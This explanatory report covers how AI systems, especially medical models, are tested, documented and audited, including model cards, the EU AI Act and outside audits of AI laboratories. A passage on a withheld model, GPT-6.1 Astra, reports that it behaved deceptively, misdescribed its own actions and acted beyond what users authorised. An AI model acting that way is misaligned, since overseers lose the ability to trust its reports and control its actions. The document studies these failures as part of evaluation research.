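Testing at several sites is the most direct way to catch a model that works in one place and not in another. The four health systems that tried the second sepsis model needed thresholds between 14 and 37, a range that a test at one of them could not have revealed. Good results at four sites still don't guarantee good results at a fifth, so Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to check the model on its own patients. They note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without this check.

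In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but nobody acts on its output. This reveals problems that tests on old records can miss, such as blood results that reach the model hours late. It also means that alerts can't affect treatment and so change the outcome the model is supposed to predict. After switching to the new sepsis model, the four health systems kept the old one running silently, which allowed a comparison on the same patients. Running both silently would have been better, but the hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts and couldn't turn them off. The ChatGPT simulation works similarly, since users never see the new model's replies.

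A silent trial can't show how people respond to a model. Nurses may ignore an accurate alert if the previous twenty were false. To find out whether patients benefit, researchers have to use the model on some patients and not on others, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. Such trials remain rare. One review of devices in the United States is titled *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

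### Staged release and monitoring

In a staged release, a company gives the model to a few users first and expands only if nothing goes wrong. Larger stages are more likely to reveal rare failures. At 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, calculator hacking would have a 70% chance of not appearing in the first 1,000 replies, but only a 3% chance of not appearing in the first 10,000. This assumes that a person or program checks every reply.

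So many recalls came in the first year that there is some support for a cautious start. Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances that expire unless the maker supplies further evidence. There is little direct evidence on how much harm staged releases prevent, because companies seldom publish the problems they caught at each stage.

Monitoring continues after release to detect drift in a model's inputs or accuracy, which can be sudden. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts.

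Changes in accuracy are harder to spot than a surge in alerts, partly because responses to a successful model's alerts change the data used to measure its accuracy. If a doctor responds to an alert and prevents sepsis, the alert is recorded as a false alarm. Responses to an alert can also make it more likely to be counted as correct, as with the second sepsis model. Wong and colleagues call this a well-known problem with no standard solution. Williams and colleagues found a different difficulty with ChatGPT, where rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, so a rise after a release isn't necessarily due to the new model.

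### TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI

Medical researchers have also written guidelines for studies of prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items that a study should report, including where the data came from and how the researchers defined the outcome and measured performance. Wong and colleagues followed it in their study of the second sepsis model.

PROBAST+AI is a 2025 tool for judging such studies. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they tested it, covering the patients and data, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. Anyone who applied them to the first sepsis model would have had to ask whether antibiotic orders should be an input, since Epic also used those orders to date the onset of sepsis.

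Both guidelines are too new for there to be good evidence of their effect, and the evidence on the original TRIPOD checklist, from 2015, is discouraging. Zamanipoor Najafabadi, Ramspek and colleagues (2020), in *TRIPOD Statement*, compared 70 articles from before and after the checklist's publication and found no overall improvement in reporting. Journals can require authors to complete a checklist, but hospitals also buy models that no journal has reviewed.

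## What must be documented, and who checks it?

Developers of the largest AI models still decide most of what they publish about them, and as of late 2026 no law in force requires them to have an outside evaluator test a model before release. The EU's AI Act will require detailed records for high-risk systems, but it lets most providers assess their own systems.

Buyers need documentation because they can't see how a developer built or tested a model. Hospitals could have learned from a standard form, for example, that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input.

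### What each document records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2021) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard set of questions, as an electronic component comes with a sheet of its operating limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a similar document for trained models. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) at IBM based their *FactSheets* on manufacturers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. AI laboratories now publish system cards, reports that accompany a new model and can run to hundreds of pages.

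| Document | Subject | Main contents | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why and how people collected the data, what it contains, how they labelled and cleaned it | Training or testing a model on unsuitable data |
| Model card | A trained model | Intended use, results for different groups and conditions, limits | Using a model for a task or population it doesn't suit |
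| FactSheet | An AI service, which may combine several models | Purpose, performance, safety, security, origin of the parts | Relying on a service without knowing how its supplier built and tested it |
| System card | A laboratory's new model and its safeguards | Tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, and the measures taken in response | Releasing or adopting a model without considering its known dangers |

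A datasheet could have helped the teams whose COVID-19 models learned to recognize ordinary pneumonia from X-rays of small children. It would have stated the children's ages, so a team that read it would have known that the images were a poor comparison for those of adult patients.

A system card that fully describes a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers record which safeguards they considered and why they chose the ones they did, and publish much of this record. They would let developers leave details such as security flaws out of the published version, especially if auditors can see them.

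### A sample model card

Here is a short model card for an invented classifier that flags possible melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs of marks on the skin. Skin types run from I (very light) to VI (very dark).

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | LesionCheck 2.1, image classifier, March 2026 |
| Intended use | Helping family doctors decide which patients to send to a skin specialist |
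| Unsuitable uses | Diagnosis without a doctor; patients with skin types V–VI; children; marks under nails or on the soles; photographs that patients take with their own phones |
| Training data | 60,000 photographs from two hospitals, 81% of them showing skin types I–II |
| Test data | 3,500 photographs from three other hospitals, with biopsy results as the correct answers |
| Acceptance criterion | The model must flag at least 85% of melanomas in every skin-type group |
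| Known limits | The test included no marks under nails or on the soles, where melanoma often appears in people with dark skin |
| Validity | These results apply to version 2.1 only |

The card would also include the results by subgroup:

| Skin type | Melanomas | Flagged | Harmless marks | Correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II | 300 | 276 (92%) | 2,000 | 1,700 (85%) |
| III–IV | 80 | 68 (85%) | 900 | 738 (82%) |
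| V–VI | 20 | 13 (65%) | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| All | 400 | 357 (89%) | 3,100 | 2,588 (83%) |

The breakdown shows that the model missed 7 of the 20 melanomas on the darkest skin. If the card gave only the overall figure of 89%, readers would not see this and the model would seem to pass easily. With only 20 cases, the true share of such melanomas that the model flags could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%, so the developer needs more photographs to find out how bad the problem is.

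### Annex IV of the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation before selling the system and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. In outline, they are:

- the system's purpose and version, and how it works with other hardware and software
- how the provider designed and built it, including any models or tools from other companies
- where the data came from, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it
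- how the provider tested the system, with dated and signed test reports
- the system's limits, including its accuracy for the particular groups it is meant for
- why the chosen performance measures are appropriate
- the arrangements for managing risk, cybersecurity and human oversight
- changes made during the system's life, and the plan for monitoring it after release
- the technical standards the provider applied, and its declaration that the system conforms to the law

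The file covers most of what a datasheet and a model card contain, and much more, but it isn't public. Its main readers are the authorities, who can ask to see it, and any outside body that assesses the system.

#### The TechOps templates

Annex IV states what to cover but doesn't provide a form. In the absence of one, legal teams often write the documentation in language that developers don't use, according to Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*. They therefore designed three free templates:

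| Template | Who fills it in | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The team that owns the dataset | Origin, labelling, cleaning, known biases, security, retention |
| Model | The team that trained the model | Intended and unsuitable uses, design, training settings, test results, checks for bias |
| Application | The team that builds the product | Deployment, monitoring, risks and incidents, tests of accuracy and robustness, human oversight |

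The application document refers to the model and data documents instead of repeating them. Each version stays unchanged once written, so an investigator can later find out what a team knew when it released a model.

In one of the worked examples, a clothing retailer estimates customers' measurements from photographs. A model called ALiSNet first extracts the customer's silhouette. According to its documentation, it works equally well across genders and skin tones but somewhat less well for certain body shapes. Even for those shapes, its average error is smaller than a trained person's usual error with a tape measure. Lucaj and colleagues note that later steps in the system could enlarge these errors, so the retailer should test the whole system for the same weakness. A developer who saw only ALiSNet's average accuracy would have had no reason to run that test.

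Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people about the templates, most of them researchers and developers. Thirteen, all without a legal background, were not familiar with the Act's documentation requirements. Eight worried about writing the same information twice, and seven thought that such complete templates would overwhelm someone responsible for a single task. One found it hard to predict how people might misuse a model. Lucaj and colleagues changed the templates in response, for instance by colour-coding the entries that a team can copy from another document. They also concluded that developers would mostly record information only if software collected it while they worked.

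The interviews helped improve the forms, but they can't show whether a completed set would satisfy the law. No regulator has had to decide this, since the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply yet.

### How well developers fill in the documents

Voluntary documents tend to leave out the information a buyer most needs. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, where developers share models. Most of the popular models had a card. Developers completed the section on training most often and the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. The cards date from before most of today's models, but the pattern could well persist, because a developer already knows how it trained a model, whereas finding the model's limits takes extra work and disclosing them may put customers off.

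The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their main sources of training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Without IBM, the average would have been about 36.

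Some of the changes in the average come from changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which brought out new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. In 2025 they revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about the fall. But the new companies can't explain why Meta lost 29 points, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

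The index measures disclosure rather than model quality, but some of the gaps make it hard for outsiders to judge test results. Wan and colleagues found that companies published many evaluations, but often with too little detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A reader of a system card therefore can't tell how much of a high score comes from contamination, the problem that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified.

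### Does documentation reduce failures?

There is little evidence that documentation reduces failures. Roughly two-thirds of responsible AI tools, a category that includes datasheets and model cards, lack even suggestive evidence that they are usable or effective. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from an earlier review by some of the same researchers.

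Liang's team wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found that adding the cards was moderately associated with more weekly downloads. This suggests that people notice model cards, but it doesn't show that the cards prevent failures, and better documentation might even help a bad model spread faster.

The case for documentation therefore rests mainly on how it could help. Writing a model card can force a developer to run a test it would have skipped, because an empty row for skin types V–VI would be embarrassing. A buyer can use the card to reject a model that is unsuitable for the intended use. After an accident, investigators can use the documentation to find out which version was running and what the developer knew about it.

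Each of these steps depends on somebody acting. The warning about dark skin on the LesionCheck card does nothing for a patient whose doctor never reads it. The software would protect patients much better if it required their skin type and gave no result for types V–VI. A long file may also be mistaken for proof of careful work. Researchers could test whether documentation reduces failures by randomly assigning some teams to use a template, then comparing their products' failures with those of other teams over several years. That would be slow and expensive, but the AI Act is about to make thousands of companies pay for documentation without this evidence.

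### Developers who check themselves

For most of the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act, including recruitment, the provider checks its own system and documentation and then declares that they meet the Act's requirements. The Act requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need it under other EU laws.

A developer may withhold a model because of its own tests. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short on safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming agent. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more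 deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, and that in some tests GPT-6.1 Astra inaccurately described what it had done.

The model also went beyond what users had authorised. It could continue a task without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools or services when that was unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* links this behaviour to the model being better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Testing only whether the model completed tasks would have shown an improvement without revealing the unauthorised actions.

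Giving up a planned launch is costly, so this is good evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can affect its decisions. It is much weaker evidence about the models OpenAI does release, because OpenAI itself sets the standard, runs the tests and decides whether a model has passed. OpenAI made the decision after a summer of incidents with its agents, when another failure would have been especially damaging.

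Companies can also lower their own standards. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave no company more than a C+ in its AI Safety Index. Its evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

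### What an outside auditor can see

How much an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access. Owotogbe and colleagues describe three levels:

| Access | What the auditor can use | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Low accuracy in fog or for one group of patients |
| Model internals ("white-box") | Also its parameters and intermediate calculations | Vulnerability to attacks that need the gradient; whether a formal proof is possible |
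| Internal records ("outside-the-box") | Also code, data, documents and the company's own test results | Data leakage, or a test that the company repeated until the model passed |

An auditor who can only query a model can check the Gaussian noise claim for the sign classifier. The auditor could also find LesionCheck's weakness on dark skin by running it on new photographs, but would need internal records to tell whether the developer had known about it. Those records are also the best way to find data leakage, which a developer's own report is unlikely to reveal.

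Two AI laboratories have started to offer the third level. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees, NPR reports. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, these four firms may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they can talk to the engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

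Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training. It will publish its findings, but its role is closer to consultancy than to an audit.

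### A trial of third-party assurance

Outside auditors also need a method. Kim and colleagues have designed one for what they call assurance. In their terms, an audit mostly examines a finished system's results and looks for violations, while assurance also examines how people built the system and recommends improvements along the way. Their prototype has four parts:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after release
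- interview questions for each role, including managers, developers, users and people whom the system affects
- a grid that rates the process and the results at each stage as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading
- a template for the final report

The report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest grade is for systems the assessor didn't get enough access to judge. This is sensible because it means a company can't avoid a bad grade by withholding its records.

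The researchers tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, which had already shut it down. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second.

The interviews uncovered problems that an accuracy test would have missed. Managers had pushed for the document tool largely to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted its intended users, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The tool never went into use. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people who needed homes, but the user had no way to find out. Staff on both projects had changed over time, and some of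 the original reasoning was lost when people left.

Six experts in auditing or governance also reviewed the method. They mostly found it clear and complete, though one considered it too general and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Some warned that two assessors might judge the same system differently.

This is an early trial with serious gaps. Kim and colleagues collected no data, performance figures or documents from either system, so they tested only the half of the method that deals with process. They applied the method themselves, and they rated the first system on a grid they had developed using that same system. They can't say whether either organisation improved as a result. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, paid for part of the research. The trial does show that a few hours of interviews can reveal why a project is in trouble, and Kim and colleagues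 conclude that outside assessment may be most valuable before anyone has built a model.

### Law and practice in late 2026

American law is moving towards outside audits of the most capable models, but slowly. Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's summary of the position in late November 2026, lists these state laws:

| State | Main requirement | In effect from |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents | January 2026 |
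| New York | The RAISE Act's rules on frontier models | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits of compliance | 2028 |

Of these, only the Illinois requirement includes a yearly outside audit. A compliance audit can show whether a company followed the rules, but that is useful only if the rules are strict enough.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. On 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord has no legal force, but it has had some effect. OpenAI cited it when announcing its November agreements, although California sued the company that same week, so the accord was not the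 only pressure on it.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed mandatory audits, but none of the bills had become law by late November. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would place outside evaluators inside AI labs. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of the risk of cyber attacks, and officials approved early customers one by one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) supported the intervention but criticised the lack of a defined standard for when a model is safe to release. Without such a standard, a company can't know what evidence to collect.

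### The arguments over outside audits

#### Independence

Evaluators depend on the companies they are supposed to judge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before its release but got four, so it narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, at least 20 business days are often necessary.

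Some evaluators also have ties to AI companies through money or access. Accenture, whose staff will evaluate Anthropic from the inside, has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but it gets free use of their models and early access to new ones. It acknowledges that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them.

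However, a completely independent evaluator may see very little, because without a company's cooperation it can only query models that are already public. METR's arrangement is a reasonable compromise, since METR controls its own methods and discloses the conflict of interest so that readers can take it into account. A law that guaranteed access would be better, because evaluators would no longer need the company's goodwill, but somebody would still have to choose and pay them. If a regulator did both and billed the company, evaluators would have less to lose by reporting bad news.

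Publication is also disputed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI has called for editorial independence. Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret, such as the exact steps for misusing a model. *Question mark over AI giants’ audits*, an opinion column in Financial Express, proposes letting companies correct facts and point out security risks, but having an independent reviewer decide what to withhold. The published version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, explain any cuts and record serious disagreements, so a company couldn't hide an embarrassing result.

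#### Cost

Thorough checks take time that companies would rather spend on the product. One expert interviewed by Kim and colleagues couldn't imagine any organisation he or she had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, partly because internal teams know the system better. Cost is an additional problem for small firms. Participants in the TechOps interviews said they couldn't afford the compliance products on the market, which also came without guarantees.

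High fixed costs can protect large companies from competition. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, warns of such "regulatory moats" in a September 2026 paper. Some of the largest companies support compulsory audits, which they can afford more easily than a new rival can.

Legislators can limit the cost of audits by requiring them only where failures would be serious, as Illinois and the federal bills broadly do by concentrating on frontier models. An audit also costs little compared with some failures. For example, an outsider who checked a few hundred of the fraud accusations from Michigan's MIDAS system could probably have found that many were false. But a focus on frontier models would miss a system like Michigan's. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly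 warns that badly designed assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public.

#### Competence

An independent auditor with plenty of time may still reach the wrong conclusion. AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko notes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems properly, and that groups of interacting agents are harder still. Auditors also have no agreed qualification. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and her article on the White House accord includes the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). The question is fair, though she has a commercial interest in accreditation.

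Developers face the same scientific difficulties as outside auditors, so these difficulties are not a reason to prefer self-assessment. Outsiders can bring knowledge that a laboratory lacks, for example in biology, and may think of tests that its staff wouldn't. The lack of good methods is a stronger argument against treating any audit as a certificate of safety. An auditor can still usefully report which claims the evidence supports, even when no test could settle whether the model is safe in general.

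Someone also has to act on what an audit finds. Miranda Bogen, who leads CDT's work on AI governance and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". An auditor might report that LesionCheck misses a third of melanomas on dark skin, but only the company, its customers or a regulator can stop doctors from using it on those patients.
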